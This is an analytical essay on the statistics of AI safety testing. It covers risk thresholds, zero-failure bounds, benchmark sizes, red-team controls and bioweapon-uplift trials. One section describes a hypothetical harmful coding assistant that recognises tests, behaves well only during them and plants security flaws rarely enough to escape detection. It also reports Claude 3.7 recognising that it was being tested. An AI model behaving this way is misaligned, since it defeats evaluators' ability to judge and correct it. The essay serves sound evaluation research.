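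### Why developers rely on judgement

Developers are also vague about how much risk they will accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One requirement was to state the most risk a company would accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

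Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that such scoring involves judgement and that it covers what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. In version 3.4, it still expresses its thresholds in words and asks developers for a "strong argument" that their models will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic also states its conclusions in words. In August 2026 it changed its assessment of the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue harmful aims of their own, from "very low" to "low". Readers cannot tell whether that means a change from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 or a much larger one.

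Anthropic's main defence is that AI is changing too fast to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has reached a threshold. Its record supports this. Recent models have beaten the best human scores on many of its automated tests of AI research, so it no longer uses them for this decision. It also thinks short biology tests may miss the danger from a model that makes all research faster. Judgement also lets the company consider evidence that no test was designed to collect. For example, the change from "very low" to "low" followed disclosures of how models had behaved during cybersecurity tests.

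These are good reasons not to let one score settle the matter, but weaker reasons to leave the standard of proof unstated. Experts could still say how likely they think it is that a model has reached a threshold, and how low that probability must be before they rule it out. The people who decide also have an interest in the answer. Under the current policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, although they share it with the board and a separate trust. Anthropic recognises that companies may disagree about what counts as a good argument, and thinks outside bodies should eventually judge the arguments of all leading developers.

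The law may discourage precision. Stelling and colleagues point out that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation. It is much easier to show that a company broke a promise to keep an upper 95 percent bound below a stated figure than a promise to provide a strong argument.

In the latest biology exercise, no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that its new model had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's method of gathering data and then deciding by feel usually leads to good decisions. He still wants to know what higher score would have changed its conclusion, though he does not ask for a complete theory of risk.

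## How much can a test with no failures show about a rare danger?

To rule out a small failure rate p at confidence level C, a test needs about ln(1/(1 − C))/p requests with no failures. The example of the 300 refusals is based on this formula. Raising the confidence level from 95 to 99.9 percent multiplies the number of requests by only 2.3, while ruling out a rate ten times lower multiplies it by ten.

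| Failure rate to rule out | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 69,075 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million | 6.9 million |

If a model refuses all 5,000 requests in a test, its developer can claim with 99 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, but with only 39 percent confidence that it is below 1 in 10,000. For rare dangers, the choice between 95 and 99 percent confidence often matters less than the choice of failure rate.

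### A million years of testing

Engineers ran into this problem when computers began to control aircraft. Regulators wanted each kind of catastrophic failure to occur less than once per billion flight hours. Two 1993 papers showed that no practical test could establish that software met this standard.

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system with a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before it fails. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait for a first failure to 114 years, but the equipment was so expensive that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

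Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two shortcuts. One was to fix each bug as it appeared and estimate future reliability from the improvement so far. In an earlier experiment, one program had failed on 98 percent of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08 percent after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would be reliable enough for an aircraft after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

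The other shortcut was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But when researchers collected 27 versions of one program and ran each on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Even a long test can miss these joint failures. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would probably reveal no joint failures, and engineers who then assumed independence would underestimate the joint rate by a factor of more than 300.

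Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by Bayesian reasoning. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate, and then sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing, should give it only even odds of lasting another 1,000. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours therefore require a billion hours of testing without a failure. A strong prior belief can shorten the test, but then most of the confidence comes from the belief. A good record with earlier projects doesn't justify a belief strong enough to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, the same kind of calculation gives it only a 92 percent chance of succeeding next time.

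The aviation software standard of the time, DO-178A, set no numerical target for software errors because its drafters did not trust any available method to verify one. Instead, it prescribed good practice in writing, checking and documenting programs. Littlewood and Strigini thought this fell far short of showing that the software was safe enough. They recommended keeping critical functions simple and separate, changing trusted designs in small steps, and adding independent safety systems so that no single program had to be almost perfect. British nuclear guidelines similarly never credited safety-critical software with a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 demands. Engineers can test a claim of that size at 95 percent confidence with about 30,000 successful demands.

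Levy and Perl (2026) report in *Bounding the Black Box* that no commercial airliner has crashed because of a failure in software certified under the aviation standard. This depends on a narrow definition of failure, because flight-control software helped cause the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 by responding as designed to false sensor readings. The record also took decades of flying to establish, so the first passengers could not have used it to judge how safe they were.

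Some engineers cited the 1993 argument in defence of the standard, arguing that nobody should demand an impossible proof. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, replied that if the grounds for confidence are limited, regulators and the public should know it. They also denied having set a fixed limit on what tests can establish. The limit depends on both the claim and the confidence level required, and it changes as testing becomes easier. By then, fast computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but the main doubts had shifted to whether the test set-up was realistic and whether the outputs were judged correctly.

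AI developers face much the same problem. They can send a model a million requests far sooner than an airline can fly a million hours, but the requests still have to differ from one another, and developers need a reliable way to spot harmful answers. If an automated grader misses one harmful answer in five, the true upper bound is 25 percent higher than the reported one.

### How far should a clean run shift the odds?

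Kaur works out how much a clean run should change someone's mind about a model. The calculation compares a dangerous model, with harm rate p, to an acceptable one with half that rate. Kaur chose half because a 50 percent reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. After n harmless answers,

likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

If a dangerous model fails on 1 in 1,000 prompts, the likelihood ratio after 520 prompts without a failure is 0.77. Someone who began with even odds that the model was dangerous should still put the probability at 44 percent.

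A regulator who considers a missed danger 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and starts from even odds, needs a ratio of 0.01 by the loss-ratio rule. Kaur finds that this takes 915 clean prompts if the dangerous rate is 1 in 100, 9,204 if it is 1 in 1,000 and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000. The loss ratio, like the confidence level, affects the number of prompts through a logarithm, so raising it from 100 to 10,000 only doubles these numbers. Two regulators who disagree greatly about how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm may therefore still want tests of similar size.

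The half-rate assumption matters more. The table varies how often the acceptable model fails, with the dangerous rate fixed at 1 in 100 and the loss ratio at 100.

| Acceptable model's harm rate | Clean prompts needed | Chance that the acceptable model gives a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 459 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 509 | 60% |
| 0.5% (Kaur's assumption) | 915 | 1% |
| 0.9% | 4,562 | Practically zero |

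A model that exactly meets Kaur's standard for acceptable risk would therefore fail the 915-prompt test 99 times out of 100. Only a much safer model is likely to pass. To recognise a model that fails 0.5 percent of the time, testers have to continue the test after some harmful answers, and they would need about 3,000 prompts on average to reach odds of 100 to 1 in the model's favour.

A test that finds a few harmful answers can still be evidence of safety. If the dangerous model has a harm rate of 1 percent, it would produce about five harmful answers in 520 prompts, so seeing only one favours the acceptable model by about 7 to 1. When harms are very rare, a single harmful answer is evidence of danger. If the dangerous rate is 1 in 100,000, one harmful answer nearly doubles the odds of danger, whereas a clean run of 520 prompts lowers them by less than half a percent.

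Kaur also calculates when a test with no failures stops being useful. If a developer can run at most 100,000 independent prompts and the dangerous failure rate is below about 1 in 72,000, passing every one won't halve the odds of danger. For harms this rare, Kaur advises looking for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

### Eight public test suites

Kaur applied these calculations to eight widely used test suites. The smallest, XSTest, has 250 prompts, and the largest, a subset of SafetyBench, has 2,100. AdvBench, one of the most cited, has 520. The table shows the chance that a model with a given harm rate produces no harmful answers.

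| True harm rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 36.8% |

Seven of the eight suites are large enough to keep the chance of missing a 1 percent harm rate below 5 percent. None is large enough to do the same for a rate of 1 in 1,000. Comparing two models is harder still. If one has a harm rate of 1 percent and the other 0.5 percent, AdvBench has only a 23 percent chance of detecting the difference. Raising that chance to 80 percent would take about 3,700 prompts per model.

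The audit measures the suites' size, not their quality, and Kaur assumed the harm rates. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless requests that test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. A perfect score on either would be little evidence of how often a model gives harmful help, whatever the sample size.

The figures also treat every prompt as an independent trial, although many prompts are rewordings of one another. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by

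1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the average number of prompts in a group and ρ measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With groups of 25 and a ρ of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. AdvBench's 520 prompts would then be worth about 153, and the upper bound after a clean run would rise from 0.57 percent to about 2 percent. Kaur warns that this is an approximation and recommends modelling the groups directly.

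Developers can also blur what they are counting. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts had led to a response judged harmful. That gives a 95 percent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent for the share of prompts that lead to such a response. But testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card did not report how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the share of harmful responses, which is closer to what users would experience.

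### Can testers get by with fewer trials?

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a 2026 conference paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, also puts the burden of proof on the claim of safety. It uses a one-sided test of whether a model's success rate at a dangerous task is below a set limit. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied this test to published evaluations and found that several widely cited ones were too small to support the policy claims made with them.

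Testers can also design a test that tolerates some failures, meaning trials in which the model succeeds at the dangerous task. To rule out a 1 percent failure rate at 95 percent confidence, a test that tolerates one failure needs at least 473 trials, compared with 299 for a test that tolerates none. A model with a true rate of 0.1 percent has a 92 percent chance of passing the larger test and a 74 percent chance of passing the smaller one. But testers must choose between the two in advance. If they run 299 trials and extend the test to 473 whenever they see exactly one failure, a model with a 1 percent rate has a 7.6 percent chance of passing, which is above the 5 percent that 95 percent confidence allows.

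A sequential test lets testers stop early without this problem. They update the likelihood ratio after each trial and stop when it crosses a limit set beforehand. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that sequential tests need up to 40 percent fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. The saving is presumably relative to larger tests that tolerate some failures, because no valid procedure can rule out a 1 percent rate at 95 percent confidence with fewer than 299 trials.

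They also correct for testing several capabilities at once, as geneticists do when they test a million variants. For ten capabilities, the simplest correction lowers the significance level for each from 5 to 0.5 percent. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 percent or more then takes 528 trials without a failure for each capability, instead of 299.

A related method also covers failures that nobody thought to look for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) adapts a technique for estimating how common unseen animal species are. After each output, testers calculate an upper bound on the total probability of what they have not yet seen, and the bound holds no matter when they stop.

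Other researchers get more information from each request. A language model chooses its words partly by chance, so one request might produce a harmful answer once in a million tries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes how to estimate that probability for each request in a small set, then extrapolate the pattern among the highest probabilities to much larger numbers of requests. The experiments covered deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the test. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), forecasts from 30 percent of a set of 7,725 queries matched the results for the rest well. This improves on counting refusals, but the later requests were of the same kind as the earlier ones. Butler and Finelli's warning also applies, because a trend that holds at moderate failure rates may not hold at very low ones, where nobody can check it.

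Levy and Perl propose a certificate based on this sort of calculation. A public authority would first set the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs that the certificate covers. "Neither parameter can be derived from engineering considerations alone", they write, comparing the choice to setting a speed limit. The developer would then make small random changes to many inputs, record how close the system comes to a wrong answer each time, and calculate an upper bound on the failure rate.

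Their example is a car's emergency braking system, for which they borrow aviation's rate of one in a billion. Their scheme makes the acceptable rate a public decision, but they don't explain why they use 99 percent confidence when discussing how many samples a rate that low requires.

Levy and Perl also bound the error with Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula that requires about ln(1/(1 − C))/(2p²) trials. Because the failure rate p is squared, a rate ten times lower takes a hundred times as many trials. For a rate of one in a billion at 99 percent confidence, the formula requires 2.3 billion billion trials, or about 73,000 years of testing at a million trials a second. The zero-failure formula requires 4.6 billion, or 77 minutes at the same speed. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality is very conservative and could keep safe systems off the market.

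Their method is also poorly suited to misuse of language models. It assumes that the recorded scores follow a normal curve after a suitable transformation, an assumption that often fails when the changes are typing errors in text. It excludes deliberate attacks and inputs outside the agreed range, which account for much of the danger from a chatbot.

### When real use differs from the test

A test with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate only for requests like those in the test. Kaur compared the wording of two well-known benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries, and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This shows that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use, though they may still resemble real attacks. There is no large public collection of attacks to check this against, and Kaur thinks building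 one is more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

Real attackers can also try many times and build on partial success. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind tested two Gemini models on a four-step task from a set meant to show whether an AI system could spread copies of itself. They ran each model ten times from the start of each step, and without help each model failed all 40 attempts. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculated how many attempts at individual steps a model could make in real use before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1 percent, at 97.5 percent confidence.

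The answer depends on what happens after a failure. Forty failures are consistent with a success rate as high as about 9 percent at each step. If every failure sends the model back to the start, it has to pass four steps in a row, which at that rate happens about once in 16,600 tries. The test then covers at least 169 attempts. If the model keeps its progress after a failure, the same 40 failures cover only 10 attempts.

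Both figures assume that the model does no better in real use than it did from the prepared starting points. The test can't show whether this is true, and Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite evidence that step-by-step tests can underestimate how often models complete a whole task.

The most serious difference would arise if a model recognised tests and behaved well only during them. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, imagine a coding assistant that is equally likely to be trustworthy or to have harmful aims. If a harmful assistant plants a security flaw in 1 percent of its tasks, whether or not it is being tested, 1,000 clean tests cut the odds that the assistant is harmful to less than 1 in 20,000. If a harmful assistant always recognises a test and behaves well during it, both kinds pass, and the odds remain 50-50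 however many tests are run.

Making the tests indistinguishable from real use would help a great deal, but a harmful assistant could still avoid detection by misbehaving less often. In one version of the example, its best strategy is to plant a flaw in about 1 of every 1,000 tasks. It then has a 37 percent chance of passing all 1,000 tests, and would plant about ten flaws over the next 10,000 tasks. Kovařík and colleagues also describe an assistant that behaves well until it sees an unmistakable sign of real use. Running more tests without such a sign would not help detect this assistant.

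These are simple models of behaviour, but the concern has some basis in fact. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce reasoning in which Claude 3.7, a 2025 model, correctly recognised that it was being tested. If a dangerous model has a 10 percent chance of recognising and passing every test, no number of clean tests can shift the odds towards safety by more than a factor of 10. That is not enough for someone who starts from even odds and has a loss ratio above 10.

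### Skilled attackers and known positives

Testers can learn much more from each trial by trying hard to make the model fail. Kaur compares fixed lists of prompts with campaigns by a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Suppose a red team succeeds against 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. Its campaigns then fail against 10 percent of dangerous models and 90 percent of acceptable ones, so a failed campaign is nine times as probable if the model is acceptable. A fixed list would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide equally strong evidence about a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. Three independent failed campaigns favour safety by 729 to 1, which is more than enough for a loss ratio of 100 if the odds start even.

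A campaign tests whether a determined attacker can get dangerous help, while a list of prompts tests how often a certain kind of request produces it. For a rare catastrophe such as a biological attack, the greater worry is usually that a determined attacker will get that help.

Kaur's 90 and 10 percent are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on both. A red team that succeeds against 90 percent of dangerous models but also 85 percent of acceptable ones learns little from failing. Five failed campaigns by that team would favour safety by less than 8 to 1, weaker evidence than a single failed campaign provided in the first example. The campaigns must also be independent. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last answer, has completed one trial, and counting it as a hundred would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

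To find out how often a red team succeeds against dangerous models, testers need a positive control, a model they know has the capability. Without one, they can't tell whether an attack failed because the model is safe or because the attack was incompetent. They also need to run enough trials on the control. If the team succeeds in 9 of 10 campaigns against it, the 95 percent lower bound on its success rate is only 61 percent. At that rate, and still assuming 10 percent success against acceptable models, a failed campaign favours safety by 2.3 to 1, instead of the 9 to 1 implied by the observed 90 percent rate.

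The control may also be easier to break than the new model, especially if the new model hides its abilities when it detects signs of a test. The testers' success rate against the control would then make a failed attack on the new model look more reassuring than it is. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such control models, but almost none publish how often their testers succeed against them.

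## What does "no significant difference" mean in trials of whether AI helps people cause harm?

A red team can find out what a model will say, but someone still has to turn the answer into a weapon. Developers therefore also want to know a model's uplift, which is how much more successful a person is at a task with the model than with other resources alone. To measure uplift, researchers randomly assign people to use either the internet alone or the internet and an AI system. Both groups attempt the same harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, such as writing a plan or doing laboratory work with safe materials, and graders score the results without knowing who had AI. Because the groups were assigned at random, a difference too large for chance to explain is probably due to the AI.

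These trials usually test the hypothesis that the AI gives no uplift, so the significance level limits only false alarms. Suppose 5 percent of people succeed with the internet alone, and AI doubles that to 10 percent. With 76 people in each group and a one-sided test at the 5 percent level, researchers would miss the doubling and report "no significant difference" more than two-thirds of the time. To detect the doubling 80 percent of the time, they would need about 340 people per group. A developer that treats the lack of a significant difference as a sign of safety is therefore more likely to get the answer it wants from a small trial. The hypothesis of no uplift corresponds to the manufacturer's choice in Neyman's example, and the public is in the customer's position.

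### Two trials from January 2024

The research organisation RAND asked 15 teams to plan a biological attack on paper (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*). Teams of three were divided among four attack scenarios, and in each scenario two teams had chatbots, a different one for each team (Walsh, 2024, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*). Experts rated how workable the plans were, and comparing the chatbot teams with internet-only teams gave a p-value of 0.64 (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear).

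RAND's abstract says that using the models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. The word "measurably" matters because a trial with so few teams could have revealed only a huge effect. With eight teams using chatbots and four using only the internet, a one-sided 5 percent test has an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect only if chatbots raise scores by at least about 1.6 standard deviations, enough to lift an average team above about 95 percent of teams without a chatbot. Yet Walsh quotes RAND's conclusion, as published with a press release, that language models "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack", and thinks this may overstate the results, partly because the teams only wrote plans.

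*Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial that OpenAI ran with 50 biologists who had PhDs and 50 students. Everyone completed five written tasks, and half of each group could use GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Graders scored the answers for accuracy on a ten-point scale. Biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on average than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. OpenAI found no statistically significant differences and concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". But according to a footnote, the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had tested only total accuracy.

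OpenAI did not report an interval for the experts' 0.88 points, but the footnote allows a rough calculation. When a result only just passes a one-sided 5 percent test, its lower 95 percent bound is zero and its upper bound is twice the estimate. If the footnote refers to the experts, their true gain could have been up to about 1.8 points. It is unknown whether a gain that large would be dangerous, and OpenAI said it did not yet know what size of increase would matter.

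### One question or fifty?

The footnote's result was not significant in the main analysis because OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons. It made 50 comparisons between people with and without GPT-4, using five measures (accuracy, completeness, innovation, time taken and difficulty) on each of five tasks, for both experts and students. If GPT-4 had no effect and the comparisons were independent, testing each at the 5 percent level would give a 92 percent chance of at least one significant result by chance alone.

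OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons and also gives geneticists their strict cutoff. For 50 comparisons, the level falls from 5 percent to 0.1 percent. A p-value of 0.02, which would be significant in a single test, is then far from significant. The correction also raises the risk of missing a real effect, from 20 percent to about 75 percent for an effect that the trial would otherwise detect 80 percent of the time.

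Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that OpenAI should not have made the correction. He said it guards against "fishing expeditions", in which a researcher tests many hypotheses and reports whichever one succeeds by luck, whereas OpenAI had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate. He compared the correction to p-hacking (trying many analyses until a weak result looks significant) in reverse, because it made a significant result look weak. He thought OpenAI had probably done this by accident.

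Marcus also pointed out that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which he compared to the 1 in 32 chance of five coins all landing tails. That calculation overstates the evidence, because the same people did all five tasks, and a group that happened to include better biologists would tend to do better on every one. He also noted that 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a high score on one task, compared with 1 of 25 without it. Chance alone would produce a split at least that favourable to GPT-4 about 17 percent of the time. But a 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about 6 percentage points in favour of the group without GPT-4 to 31 points in favour of the group with it, so the data are also consistent with a very large uplift.

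Marcus is right on the main question. Correcting for 50 comparisons makes sense if a significant result on any one of them would be cause for alarm, but the average accuracy of all experts was a natural thing to test on its own. OpenAI had already accepted part of this criticism in its report, which says that common statistical methods aim to minimise false positives, whereas in tests of model risk false negatives are "potentially much more costly". It also says that 100 participants were enough to detect only very large effects. But the company still used the correction in its main result, and most readers would have seen only the words "not statistically significant".

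*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter significance level of 0.005 for new claims that AI has an effect, because false positives would set bad precedents in a young field. That is sensible for a claim that AI makes office workers more productive, but in a misuse trial it would make researchers much more likely to miss a real danger unless they also recruited more people. The guidelines also recommend reporting effect sizes and confidence intervals, which would at least show how large an uplift remains possible.

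### Novices in a laboratory

Written plans can't show whether people would succeed at a laboratory bench. To test this, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran what they describe as the largest and longest trial of its kind in a physical laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to work on harmless tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus. Seventy-seven could use the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions, and 76 could use only the internet. The researchers registered their main measure, completing all three core tasks, before the trial began.

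| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62, p = 0.759 |
| Growing cells, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | p = 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | p = 0.025 |
| A typical task, estimated afterwards | – | – | 1.42 | 95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

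Four people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five without it. Hong and colleagues conclude that the models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures but were associated with a modest benefit in performance. The first conclusion fairly describes the results observed in the trial, but the interval for the ratio of success rates with and without AI extends to 2.62. If 6.6 percent of novices succeed without AI, up to about 17 percent might succeed with it.

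Hong and colleagues expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to finish, and chose a sample large enough to have a 90 percent chance of detecting that difference. But the tasks turned out to be much harder and far fewer people finished, so the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers say the trial was underpowered.

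The result is more informative in percentage points than as a ratio. The trial was planned around a difference of 21.6 points, but a 95 percent interval calculated from the nine successes extends to only about 7 points in favour of AI. This is good evidence against the large absolute effect that the trial's designers had expected. The ratio may matter more for misuse, though, because if very few would-be attackers succeed now, a small absolute increase could still double or triple the number of attacks.

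The other rows of the table suggest some benefit, which a reader could not tell from p = 0.759 alone. Unlike OpenAI, Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several individual tasks, because each task reflects a different skill and they considered a correction overly conservative. People with AI also got further through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The last row comes from a Bayesian model that combines the tasks and gives an 85.5 percent probability that AI helps with a typical task of this kind. The researchers built that model after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the registered comparison. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the organisation that ran the trial, calls the results a "positive trend".

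*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger uplift on computer-based tasks than the laboratory trial did. In the study, 57 novices worked on biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with a 95 percent interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The low end of this interval is about the same as the high end of the laboratory trial's. The assignment was not fully random, since ten participants alternated between the two conditions in a fixed order. The two studies measured different abilities, and someone planning an attack would probably need both.

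### Adding a minimum size

A statistically significant effect can be too small to matter, so some researchers now require uplift to be both significant and large. Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, applied such a rule in a study of 527 novices who wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Some used an unreleased AI model from the start. Others first planned without it, and some of these then revised their plans with its help. Experts rated all the plans on several measures.

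The team would declare "material uplift" only if at least one measure showed a difference that was significant at the 5 percent level after a Bonferroni correction and was at least 10 percent of the measure's scale. The same measure had to pass both tests for plans written from scratch and again for revised plans. Only the radiological domain met these conditions. Amazon then added safeguards, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when the researchers retested it.

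Deciding beforehand how large an effect would be worrying improves on the 2024 trials. But the rule compares the estimate itself with that size, as Anthropic does with its cutoffs, so on any one measure it will miss an uplift of exactly 10 percent of the scale at least half the time. The measure has to pass in two comparisons, which raises that minimum to three quarters if the two are independent. The correction makes a miss on any one measure more likely still, although using several measures gives the rule more chances to detect something. The team's finding of no material uplift in the biological domain therefore doesn't show that the uplift is below 10 percent.

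A much smaller trial led to a firmer conclusion. In November 2026, the developers of a new model called Beam gave ten novices access to it and another ten access to an existing model, Kimi K3, and asked them to write a plan within five hours. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the study as not statistically significant, but concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift" to novices. Even if the ten Beam users were a random sample of novices, one of them scoring above zero is consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a true rate as high as 39 percent. The trial also had no group without AI, so it could compare Beam with Kimi K3 but could not measure how much either model helps novices beyond what they could do with the internet alone.

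### Ruling out an uplift that matters

Medical researchers have a better method for showing that a difference is small. To find out whether a cheaper drug is nearly as good as the standard one, they use a non-inferiority test. They first choose a margin, the largest disadvantage they would accept, and then test the hypothesis that the new drug is worse by at least that much. An equivalence test also checks that the new drug is not better by more than the margin. In a misuse trial only an increase is worrying, so a one-sided test is enough. Researchers choose the smallest uplift that would matter, and clear the model only if the upper confidence bound on its uplift is below that threshold.

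As with the 95/95 criterion, the significance level now limits the chance of missing a real danger. A small trial usually won't show that a model is safe, even if the model is harmless, so developers have a reason to pay for a bigger one.

Suppose 5 percent of people succeed with the internet alone, and experts decide that an increase to 10 percent would be serious. The margin, d, is then 5 percentage points. If AI actually makes no difference and both groups succeed at the same rate, p, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

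n = (a + b)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²,

where a and b are the numbers of standard deviations that correspond to the two permitted errors. For a 5 percent chance of missing a dangerous uplift, a is 1.645. For an 80 percent chance of clearing a harmless model, b is 0.842. With p and d both at 0.05, the answer is 6.18 × 0.095 / 0.0025, or about 235 people per group and 470 in all.

| Permitted chance of missing a 5-point uplift | People per group, 80% chance of clearing a harmless model | People per group, 90% chance |
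|---|---|---|
| 5% | 235 | 326 |
| 1% | 382 | 495 |
| 0.1% | 588 | 727 |

If each group had only 76 people and 5 percent of each succeeded, the upper bound on the uplift would be about 5.8 percentage points, so the researchers could not clear the model. In a conventional trial, they would report the same result as "no significant difference".

The novice trial's one-sided 95 percent upper bound is almost exactly at the threshold, at 4.9 or 5.4 percentage points depending on which standard formula one uses. The bound is that low with only 153 people because the AI group happened to do slightly worse.

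Stating the margin as a ratio makes the test harder. To rule out a doubling of the internet group's success rate, researchers would need about 490 people per group, because they must also allow for error in the trial's estimate of that rate. Before the trial, they should therefore choose the margin and whether to state it as a ratio or a difference.

Choosing the margin requires a judgement about harm. One starting point comes from Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, in which forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the novice trial found a fivefold uplift. The existing trial's upper limit was 2.62, so someone who worries only about a fivefold uplift could consider it ruled out for the models of mid-2025, but someone who thinks a twofold uplift is already too much could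 not rule that out. The forecast connects a laboratory result with the harm that people want to prevent, but it is only informed opinion, and many of the same people had expected the trial to find a much larger effect than it did.

A developer that tests uplift on five tasks does not need a Bonferroni correction if it will clear its model only when all five upper bounds are below their margins. If the model gives dangerous uplift on any task, it has at most a 5 percent chance of passing that task's test, and so at most a 5 percent chance of passing all five. The developer needs a correction only if it wants to clear each task separately, as with the ten capabilities in the earlier example.

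A margin would also make it possible to test an argument that AI developers already use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers often argue a system is "no worse than baseline" when nobody can say what safe performance would be. A trial can support that claim only if someone has said how large a difference would count as worse.

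### Who takes part, and how long the answer lasts

Trials of this size are expensive, but a large developer can afford them. In an account published by METR (2026), one of the novice trial's co-authors puts its cost at $1.9 million and says four people worked on it full-time for more than a year. The 470 people in the example are about three times as many as that trial had, but the cost should rise less than threefold because most of it is fixed. The co-author considers a shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. Using realistic dangerous tasks can also limit a trial's size. OpenAI kept its sample small because everyone who took part would learn something about making biological weapons.

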